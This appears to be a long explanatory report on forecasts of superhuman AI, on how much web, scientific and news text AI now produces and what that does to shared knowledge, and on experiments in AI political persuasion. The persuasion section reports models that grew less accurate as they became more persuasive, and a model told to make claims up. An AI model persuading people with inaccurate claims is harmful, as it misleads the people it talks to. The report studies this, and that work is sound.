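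Learning on the job is a harder problem. A new lawyer learns from a partner's corrections, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it keeps only what fits in its notes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this makes models far less useful than their test scores suggest, though he thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does.

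LeCun has also repeatedly said that machines will one day surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. He and Marcus object to current methods, and methods change a lot in fifty years. In 1976 neural networks were out of fashion, and backpropagation, the procedure that trains today's models, didn't become widely known until a decade later. If current methods lack something essential, forecasts of superhuman AI by 2031 are unlikely to come true, but a forecast for 2076 fails only if nobody finds what is missing in two generations of well-funded research.

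### When nobody can mark the answer

The evidence from 2026 better fits the objection that reinforcement learning works mainly where a program can check the answer. According to thezvi in *AI #189*, OpenAI's October release of mathematics included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average of three hours of computing per question. No program can check a foreign policy in the same way, and METR found in tests that models were much weaker on tasks that require judgement. An AI might therefore be superhuman at mathematics but remain mediocre at strategy for a long time.

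One reply is that people can make more subjects checkable. Lean lets computers check proofs that referees used to spend months reading, and simulations can test some kinds of engineering designs. But no simulation can reliably show whether a peace treaty will hold.

Another reply is that many judgements can eventually be graded by their results. Suppose a company let AI choose 1,000 research projects, each of which took three years to succeed or fail. It would have 1,000 graded decisions after three years and, if it repeated this every three years, 16,000 by 2076. That is far fewer than the attempts in a training run for mathematics, and the projects would be enormously expensive. But a scientist makes perhaps a few dozen such choices in a career, and some scientists become very good at them. So people can acquire good judgement from little feedback, although they start with brains that evolution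 shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

Researchers don't yet know whether machines can learn from so little. The objection is a strong argument against superhuman AI by 2031, because five years allow only one or two rounds of slow feedback. Over fifty years, it holds only if nobody invents a way for machines to learn judgement as efficiently as people do.

### El Louadi's zero, a year later

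El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described the idea. According to the paper, no system had improved itself autonomously for any length of time. Experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and humans had devised every major new method between 2023 and 2025.

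Taken literally, his claim still holds. People direct the research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind its recent models. But AI was already helping to build AI when El Louadi wrote. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, had cut the training time of its Gemini models by about 1 per cent. This is a small feedback loop of the kind Good had in mind, though far from an intelligence explosion.

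El Louadi also concluded that progress showed no sign of acceleration. He supported this with a chart in which an "observed" line shows error falling smoothly from 2012 to 2025. But he calculated that line from the growth of training compute, using a scaling law, instead of plotting measured errors. The chart can't show whether AI has begun to speed up research, because the calculation leaves out everything except compute.

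His second chart compares annual research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Spending rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion, while gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already scoring around 90 per cent, so gains had to shrink however much companies spent.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed since October 2025 is evidence against El Louadi's broader conclusion. It isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up AI caused, and one year at one company is a short record. El Louadi's claim that nobody has seen AI improve itself without people still stands, and it is a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion in the next year or two. The sixty years without self-improvement add little to that reason, because for nearly all of that time no program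 could do any useful AI research. AI's failure to improve itself in 1985 therefore doesn't help predict whether it will in 2040.

### Power, chips, data and money

El Louadi is right that progress has become very expensive, and costs can't multiply forever. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that electric power, the tightest limit, would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. The supply of chips would allow about 9 × 10^29. Epoch AI also estimated that developers would use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. After that they would have to rely more on images, video, text written by models, and practice on problems with checkable answers.

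Cost becomes a limit soon afterwards. Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and found that costs were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single run would cost 1 per cent of the world's annual output by about 2035.

Investors could lose patience well before the fifty years are up. El Louadi calls the current spending a bubble and borrows the economist David McWilliams's description of AI chips as "digital lettuce", because they lose their value so quickly. When Britain's railway mania collapsed in the 1840s, the track stayed useful for generations, but five-year-old chips would be worth little to anyone who tried again to build superhuman AI.

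Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Suppose this continues until 2030, after which spending stops rising, algorithms improve only 1.3-fold a year, and the price of computing keeps falling a hundredfold every 16 years. Effective compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take a little over four years instead of one. If superhuman AI requires some fixed amount of effective compute, this slowdown would delay it as follows.

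| Arrival at today's pace | Arrival with a slowdown after 2030 |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 2034 |
| 2036 | 2055 |
| 2041 | 2076 |
| 2046 | 2097 |

So a slowdown barely affects the earliest forecasts, but it could put superhuman AI outside the fifty-year window for anyone who would otherwise expect it after 2041. If algorithms stopped improving as well, that date would move to about the end of 2035. A slowdown is a better argument against the fifty-year claim than most sceptics' arguments about what language models can't do. It also means superhuman AI could be quite likely in the next ten years but, if it hasn't arrived by then, much less likely in each later year.

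The table's assumptions are rather pessimistic, though. Spending could keep rising with the economy, and a power shortage in 2030 would mostly be a shortage of power stations and transmission lines, which countries can build in 10 or 15 years. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so AI's current electricity use reflects today's chips and algorithms rather than a requirement of intelligence. Fifty years is a long time to get closer to the brain's efficiency.

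### Slow experiments, slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people confuse three things that happen at different speeds. Capability is what a model can do in a test. An application is a product that uses this capability to do something useful reliably. Diffusion is the spread of applications through workplaces, which have to change their habits, rules and training to benefit. Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but the large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around electric motors.

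Turning an AI capability into a working application can be hard, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had looked accurate in the company's own checks, but it missed two-thirds of the cases when independent researchers tested it on hospital patients. Driverless cars also took far longer to reach the public than their demonstrations suggested. Google began its project in 2009 and didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, in part of one American metropolitan area.

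These are strong reasons to expect AI to change the economy over decades. They are much weaker evidence about when superhuman AI will exist, because a system in a laboratory could outperform the best lawyers while every law firm still refused to use it. Slow adoption would delay superhuman AI only if AI had to learn on the job from the people it worked with. In that case, a hospital that kept AI away from its patients would also keep it from getting the experience it needed to improve. Even so, the eleven years that driverless cars took make superhuman AI by 2031 look less likely, but hardly affect the odds for 2076.

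Whether the need for slow experiments could stop superhuman AI from arriving also depends on how long they take. A new drug typically takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients. Fifty years would allow four or five such cycles in a row and many more in parallel, and human researchers would have to wait for the same results.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that in some tasks the best people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve. They predict, for example, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters at predicting elections and other political events, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple software. Much of what decides an election is chance or private information, and more intelligence can't remove either.

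If many intellectual tasks had ceilings this low, fifty years wouldn't help, because there would be no superhuman level to reach. But it is hard to establish in advance that a task has a low ceiling. Many mathematicians presumably assumed that the problems AI solved in 2026 would take people decades more to solve. A low ceiling is also more plausible for forecasting than for drafting contracts, designing chips or diagnosing disease, where people make errors that better use of the available information would prevent. A machine could still count as superhuman if a few tasks had low ceilings and it was better than people at nearly everything else.

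### War, law or an agreed halt

People could also stop superhuman AI deliberately. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the leading companies to slow down together, and the heads of several rivals quickly agreed. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone who worked on it, while President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. Common Dreams reported that in late November Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

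The measures that exist so far are much weaker. The leading American companies signed a safety accord at the White House, but thezvi's *AI #188* describes it as "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it failed alignment tests, so companies will sometimes give up a release. But an agreed halt has to include China, and China rejected Amodei's call, according to a Rest of World headline linked in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

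Some people oppose a ban even if other countries would join it. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* denies that AI is heading for a sudden leap past human control, and warns that holding AI back could deprive the world of vaccines and other defences against real threats. The essay still favours government standards and independent testing. These measures might delay some models by months, which would not change a forecast for 2076.

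People have sometimes held back from using a technology for decades. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. The ban on biological weapons is a more worrying precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme. Superhuman AI looks more like biological weapons than human cloning, because a government that built it in secret would expect a large advantage.

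For now, inspectors could find a violator fairly easily, since the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. But if the cost of a given training run fell at the slow rate used in the table above, a project that costs 100 billion dollars today would cost 100 million in about 13 years. A treaty that began by limiting only the largest training runs would have to cover smaller and smaller ones over time. To last fifty years, it would probably also have to restrict research on algorithms and the manufacture of better chips.

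War could stop AI research without anyone agreeing to stop it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war there might set the industry back by years. But even a complete ten-year halt barely lowers Davidson's estimate for 2076, and a thirty-year halt lowers it from 12 to about 5 per cent. Only a catastrophe that also destroyed much else could end AI research for most of the century.

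A lasting ban would prevent superhuman AI from arriving within fifty years. But governments are unlikely to impose and enforce one for decades unless they believe superhuman AI is a real prospect, so a ban is hard to use as an argument that superhuman AI is too remote to worry about.

### Accepting the direction, doubting the speed

What Williams calls "responsible AI scepticism" fits these arguments best. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny what they can plainly do, or claim that progress is about to stall. She also doesn't assume that human abilities have a mysterious source that machines could never reproduce. Williams counts Pinker and Narayanan among the responsible sceptics.

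Responsible sceptics doubt three predictions about the next few years: that AI will take over AI research and greatly accelerate it, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Williams thinks their arguments show, at most, that all this will be slower and less dramatic than believers expect, and he doesn't think the best of them challenge the direction of change.

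One of his reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a prediction of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is sensible, but much of the argument's strength depends on how fast the change is predicted to be. The claim that machines will outperform the best people at some point in the next fifty years is less extraordinary, and anyone who accepts the direction of change already accepts much of it.

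Williams's doubts about scale weaken the fifty-year claim more than his doubts about speed. He suggests that superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful than its proponents expect. By 2076, AI might prove theorems that no person can follow and design better chips than any engineer, while the best novelists, diplomats and judges of research still outperform it. Whether that would count as superhuman AI depends on how many exceptions "nearly all" allows.

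## How much content is now made by AI, and what does it do to shared knowledge?

Existing models can already fill the web with text, songs and videos, whether or not superhuman AI arrives by 2076. The most familiar worry is AI slop, although Kommers and colleagues argued in January 2026 that it can't be precisely distinguished from other content.

Researchers mostly measure whether AI helped to make something, because they can't measure slop directly. A nurse who asks a chatbot to polish her English can therefore count as much as a spammer who generates a thousand pages.

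### A tenth of English pages, or a third

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that scans the web roughly once a month. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. Among pages entirely in English, the share was 32.8 per cent.

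*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI in only 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. It used the same archive and the same open detector, made by the company Pangram.

Some of the gap comes from AI text that the detector misses. Visokay and colleagues corrected for this, while Bestvater and colleagues at Pew reported the share of pages flagged, without a correction. But if the detector catches about 72 per cent of AI text, correcting Pew's figure raises it only to about 13 per cent. Pew probably also used a stricter setting, which would miss more AI text. Its detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before ChatGPT in the other study. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters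 of main text, which raises the AI share if AI rarely writes such pages. Until somebody runs both methods on the same pages, a fair summary is that AI wrote or helped write between a tenth and a third of English pages.

Estimates for new pages agree more closely. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive and found that AI had written or helped to write about 35 per cent of newly published websites by mid-2025. The Pew team also found 35 per cent for pages published since ChatGPT's release. But according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. Both teams used Pangram's detectors, so their estimates could share the same errors.

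The marketing firm Graphite gives a higher figure for new English articles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports Graphite's finding that mostly AI-generated articles reached 48 per cent of the total within two years of ChatGPT's release, and have stayed near half since early 2025. AI's share of all pages, however, has been rising faster since then. If AI made a constant half of new pages, that rise would slow as the share approached half. Graphite counted only articles and lists, so the extra growth probably comes from other kinds of pages. Visokay and colleagues found that nearly four-fifths of the growth came from sites that few others link to, such as those of hair salons, roofing contractors and dog-walkers.

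### What false alarms do to a small share

Some detectors learn from texts that researchers have labelled as written by humans or machines. Others measure how easily a language model can predict each word, because models tend to write predictable text. This second kind can wrongly flag human text that is also predictable. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that its predictability-based method flagged a site that hosts the Bible, probably because the Bible appears so often in models' training data.

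Suppose AI wrote 2 per cent of 1,000 pages, and a detector flags 90 per cent of AI pages and 5 per cent of human ones. It will flag 18 of the 20 AI pages and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 human pages. A researcher who reports the share of flagged pages as the share written by AI will get 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true figure.

| True AI share | AI pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Reported share | Flags that are wrong |
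|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 6.7% | 73% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 13.5% | 33% |
| 40% | 360 | 30 | 39.0% | 8% |

At 40 per cent, the pages that the detector misses nearly cancel out its false alarms, and the reported share is almost right. For any share, a researcher who knows both error rates can correct the result:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*),

where *f* is the proportion of human pages that the detector flags and *s* is the proportion of AI pages that it catches. In the first row, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives 0.02, the correct answer.

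It is hard to know *f*. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector so that it flagged 1 per cent of human texts in tests. They ran it on pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, so nearly every flag had to be false. It flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones, apparently because site templates set it off. They built these rates into their estimates.

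He and Govindan found that AI had written most of the text on 20.9 per cent of the English sites they sampled from the first seven months of 2026, up from 2.0 per cent in late 2022. They consider this a lower bound because cheap detectors often miss text from the newest models. They reduced false alarms by judging whole sites from 15 pages each, and their method wrongly flags only about 0.12 per cent of human-written sites.

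False alarms can't easily explain growth on that scale. A detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of human-written pages in 2021 should wrongly flag the same share in 2026, unless people have started to write more like chatbots.

### Papers, newspapers and encyclopedias

To estimate how much of the scientific literature is written with AI, researchers usually count words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "underscore". *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks twenty of these words on the preprint site arXiv. Their share of the words in abstracts rose from 0.24 to 0.55 per cent between 2015 and 2025, and their share in the papers themselves rose by almost the same proportion.

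To turn word counts into a share of papers, researchers have to estimate how common these words would be if nobody used AI, which they can't observe after 2022. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) tests three assumptions about this. Its main estimate is that 54 per cent of astronomy papers in 2025 had AI help, but under another assumption the figure is 80 per cent. Authors have also learned to avoid the telltale words, so a method that assumes AI always leaves the same trace will undercount its use as authors get better at hiding it.

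Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found an excess of such words in 89 per cent of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives about 27 per cent for abstracts in its field that year. These figures are poor evidence about which field uses AI more, because the first covers whole papers and the second only abstracts.

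These figures don't mean that science is filling with slop. Only 0.81 per cent of astronomy papers in 2025 disclosed using AI, but nearly all authors who disclosed it, that year or in others, said they had used it to improve grammar or clarity or to edit their language.

The evidence from journalism is more worrying. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. A detector flagged about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated, most often in small local papers. The flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain made-up claims.

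Sites with strict editors seem to attract or keep less AI text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, cites earlier estimates that put AI text at about 40 per cent of news contributions on Medium and Quora, where almost anyone can publish, but a little over 5 per cent of new articles on the English Wikipedia.

### Published is not the same as seen

AI text does little harm to readers if nobody visits the page it is on. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how central they are, based on how many important sites link to them. Over the whole study period, someone following links at random would have spent about 30 per cent of their time on the 900 or so most central sites, which include the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. In August 2026, 11.6 per cent of pages on the most central sites contained AI text, compared with 27.5 per cent on the least central.

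Search engines also filter what people see, though perhaps not equally well. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* classifies 14 per cent of the articles in the first two pages of Google results in June 2025 as AI-generated, and 7 per cent of those in first place. Graphite puts its detector's false-positive rate at 4.2 per cent and its miss rate at 0.6 per cent. The correction above lowers the two shares to about 10 and 3 per cent. Graphite's business is helping companies attract visitors, so independent confirmation would be useful.

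Bing looks less selective. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) reports that mostly AI-written sites made up nearly 10 per cent of the sites in Bing's results, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample, and did not rank significantly lower than other sites. In later work, He and Govindan put the share in Bing's 2025 results at 13.6 per cent. About two-thirds of their how-to searches returned at least one such site in the top twenty results.

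The gap between how much AI content is published and how much is consumed is widest in music. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving about 50,000 wholly AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of all new tracks. They accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70 per cent of those plays fraudulent, meaning that bots had played the tracks to generate royalties.

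Video recommendation systems can put AI slop in front of people. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and found that AI had generated 21 per cent of the first 500 short videos it was shown. In March 2026 *The New York Times* estimated that about 40 per cent of the videos YouTube recommended to children appeared to be AI slop. Both samples are small and come from one platform, but unlike counts of uploads, they measure what viewers were offered.

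### Does cheap text crowd out careful work?

An article that will earn 20 dollars in advertising isn't worth paying a writer 200 dollars for, but it is worth generating for a few cents. Many AI pages are therefore probably ones that nobody would have paid a person to write, and they add to human work without replacing it. This fits He and Govindan's findings that mostly AI-written sites more often sell goods and services, less often try to win regular readers, and seem to make their money from one-off visits.

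The harm to careful work is clearer where a person has to check each submission. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that a vast number of devices use to transfer data. In January 2026 he announced that curl would stop paying people for finding security flaws, after a stream of AI-written reports described flaws that didn't exist. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023, when it received hundreds of machine-written stories in a single month. In both cases, honest researchers and writers lost an opportunity. How common this is across all kinds of work is unknown.

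Dolezal and colleagues used monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025 to test whether the web as a whole got worse as AI's share rose. Pages became more alike in meaning, and more of them had a positive tone. AI pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another than other pages were, although both groups scored very low on the scale, at 0.070 and 0.053 respectively. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy, links to outside sources or variety of style. Most of the American adults they surveyed believed that accuracy and style had both declined.

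The 33 monthly samples may be too few to detect a modest fall in accuracy, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already filled the web with falsehoods. It can be consistent with the newspaper study because newspapers start from a high standard, so an AI article can be much worse than a reporter's and still be no worse than the average web page.

### Readers who stop at the answer

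Answer engines, such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's results, use other people's pages to answer questions, so users often have no reason to visit those pages. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when it didn't. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits.

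That is a drop of nearly half in clicks on ordinary results, but summaries appeared in only about 18 per cent of searches at the time. If those searches would otherwise have produced clicks at the normal rate, total clicks fell by about 8 per cent. The effect could be smaller, because Google tends to show summaries for simple questions that people might have answered from the results page anyway. It could also be larger today, because Google now shows summaries more widely.

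Publishers have reported bigger losses. Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute published in January 2026. These figures also reflect changes in Google's rankings and in the news itself. Google said in August 2025 that total clicks from its search engine to websites were roughly stable, but it didn't publish the data.

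The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human visits fell by about 8 per cent in 2025, and blamed both generative AI and people looking things up on social media. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but it finds its donors and new editors among its readers. Its costs have also risen, as programs that collect training data helped push up the bandwidth used for its images and videos by 50 per cent between January 2024 and spring 2025.

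The harm here is to the supply of facts. Today, a correct AI summary benefits both the reader and the company that produced it, but the newspaper that sent a reporter to the court hearing gets nothing and may not send one next year. The traffic losses are well documented. They plausibly lead to fewer reporters, but that effect is harder to measure because local newspapers were closing long before ChatGPT.

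### Questions that nobody posts any more

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers ask questions and volunteers answer them in public. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT weren't much help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to these sites. Votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, which suggests ChatGPT was replacing good questions as well as bad ones.

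Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline of about 12 per cent in daily visits to Stack Overflow. They saw no similar fall in Reddit's communities for programmers, and suggested that social ties kept people there. Forums that offer only answers seem more likely to lose visitors than those where people also enjoy the company.

Stack Overflow users posted about 200,000 questions a month at the site's peak in 2014, but only a few thousand by the end of 2025. AI didn't cause all of the decline, since questions were already falling before ChatGPT and many newcomers disliked the strict moderation. The comparison with Russian and Chinese sites is therefore better evidence of AI's effect than the long-term decline.

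A programmer who asks a chatbot usually gets help faster, so the decline partly reflects how useful AI is. But chatbot answers don't add to the public record. Thousands of strangers could use and correct an answer on Stack Overflow, while an answer in a private chat helps one person. Future models may also have less to learn from when a new programming language appears, unless companies train them on those private chats, in which case the companies would own much of the knowledge that used to be public.

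### When models learn from models

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models that learn repeatedly from the output of earlier models. A model that only fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how it happens:

1. Draw *n* values from real data with variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread.
2. Calculate the mean and variance of those values, and use them to define a new bell curve.
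3. Draw *n* values from the new curve, fit another curve to them, and repeat.

The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean, because they determine their own mean. The fitted variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean, is therefore slightly too small. On average it equals σ² × (1 − 1/*n*). After *g* generations the average has fallen to

σ² × (1 − 1/*n*)^*g*.

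If *n* is 100, each generation loses 1 per cent of the variance on average, so about 37 per cent (0.99^100) is left after 100 generations. A typical run keeps only about 13 per cent, but a few runs keep much more and raise the average.

Rare values disappear fastest. At the start, about 1 value in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. When 37 per cent of the variance is left, only about 1 in 1,000 lies more than that same distance from the model's own mean. In a language model, the equivalent of a rare value might be text in an unusual dialect or about a rare disease.

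In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

The decline depends on discarding the original data. If 10 per cent of each generation's sample comes from the original data, the variance in the bell-curve example settles at more than 90 per cent of its starting value. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept 10 per cent of the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied adding each generation's output to the old data instead of replacing it. In a simple linear model, the error then never exceeds about 1.6 times that of the first generation, however many generations follow.

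AI companies are closer to this second case. They have archives from before 2022, they filter what they collect, and about three-quarters of pages in the latest crawl that Visokay and colleagues studied still contain no AI text. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly the first stage of training, because later stages mostly use newly made data or practice tasks. Models have also kept improving as AI's share of the web has grown, so a general collapse looks unlikely.

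Old archives can't supply new facts, though, and some languages have little human-written text. In 2025 Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic Wikipedia almost alone, asked Wikimedia to close it because people had filled it with faulty machine translations. Translation programs learn from Wikipedia in small languages, so later programs can learn the same errors.

### Bans, labels and watermarks

Wikipedia has done more than most sites to limit AI-generated text. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed to let volunteers nominate suspected AI articles for fast deletion. In March 2026, they banned using language models to generate or rewrite article text, except to copy-edit one's own writing or translate from another edition. Since September 2026, the editing page has also warned people who paste in text with traces of a chatbot.

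It is too early to say how well the ban works. Editors look for invented references and leftover chatbot phrases, so they catch careless users more easily than careful ones. The estimate of 5 per cent for new articles dates from August 2024, so repeating that study would be a good test of the ban.

Voluntary labelling has largely failed. Saad and Ting found one disclosure for about every 66 astronomy papers with a trace of AI. In the newspaper study, researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found no disclosure in about 95 per cent. Writers have little reason to disclose AI use if readers will think less of them for it. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI content since September 2025, but such a law is hard to enforce against someone who removes the label.

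Watermarking doesn't rely on the author's honesty. In one common method, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 should. A text with 130 would be very suspicious, since chance would produce a count that high in fewer than one in 50,000 texts.

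This watermarking method doesn't work on very short texts, and paraphrasing the text with another model can remove the mark. People can also use a freely downloadable model that adds no mark. Dolezal and colleagues therefore doubt that watermarking rules will be enough, and prefer systems that let people prove a human made something. Such systems would help photographers with suitable cameras more than novelists, because a novelist could copy out a chatbot's words by hand.

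Detectors have become good enough to filter content in bulk. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it wrongly flagged only two as AI-written. Using a detector to judge one person's work is riskier. In October 2026 the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put their winning story under review, days after announcing it, because a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the matter is unresolved.

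### Old spam and new readers

People were flooding the web with bad text long before ChatGPT. Around 2010, content farms paid freelancers a few dollars an article to answer popular searches. Google changed its rankings in 2011 to push such sites down, which affected about 12 per cent of searches in the United States. Spam has made up roughly half of all email for years, yet most people see little of it. If AI text is like earlier spam, a rising share of AI pages is mainly a problem for the companies that run filters, and Google's search results suggest that those companies have coped fairly well so far.

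AI also widens access to knowledge. Dolezal and colleagues note that it can help people who write in a second language or read with difficulty, summarize complicated documents, and translate text into languages with little written material. If a biologist in Jakarta uses AI to improve her English and referees no longer mark her down for it, that is a real gain, and studies of scientific writing count her paper as AI-assisted. AI summaries also usually save readers time, even when those readers then don't visit the original website.

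These replies are convincing about much of the AI text on the web, particularly because there is only weak evidence that it has made the average page less accurate. They don't address the loss of readers and contributors, because filters can't bring back people who already got their answers elsewhere. Payment from AI companies might help. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to license articles from News Corp, in a deal reportedly worth more than 250 million dollars over five years. Stack Overflow also sells AI companies access to its archive, but doesn't pay the volunteers who wrote it.

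## Do AI persuasion and fakes change what people believe and trust?

A false article that nobody believes does little damage, however many copies exist. AI content can harm public life by changing what people believe, changing what they do, or making them trust true information less. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a voter can change her mind about a tax and still vote as she always has, and someone who has never fallen for a fake video may still start to doubt real ones.

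### What nine minutes with a chatbot does to an opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes in which the model tried to persuade them. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

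In these experiments, giving the models personal information about people added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, though many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting such information. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered much more, and each extra claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points.

Most of the claims (81 per cent) were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

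Falsehoods don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." More likely, a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

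### Against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. The 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a chat about a non-political topic, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

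AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and gave the debaters eight hours of practice with a tool that showed what AI would have said, the two were equally persuasive. AI's advantage in text chat, where writing fast helps a lot, may therefore not carry over to doorstep conversations or televised debates.

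Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt the other side had made things up.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Any measurable effect so long after a 14-minute chat is impressive, but about 85 per cent of it had gone.

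### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The same ability can correct errors. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Most of those theories were old and had plenty of evidence against them.

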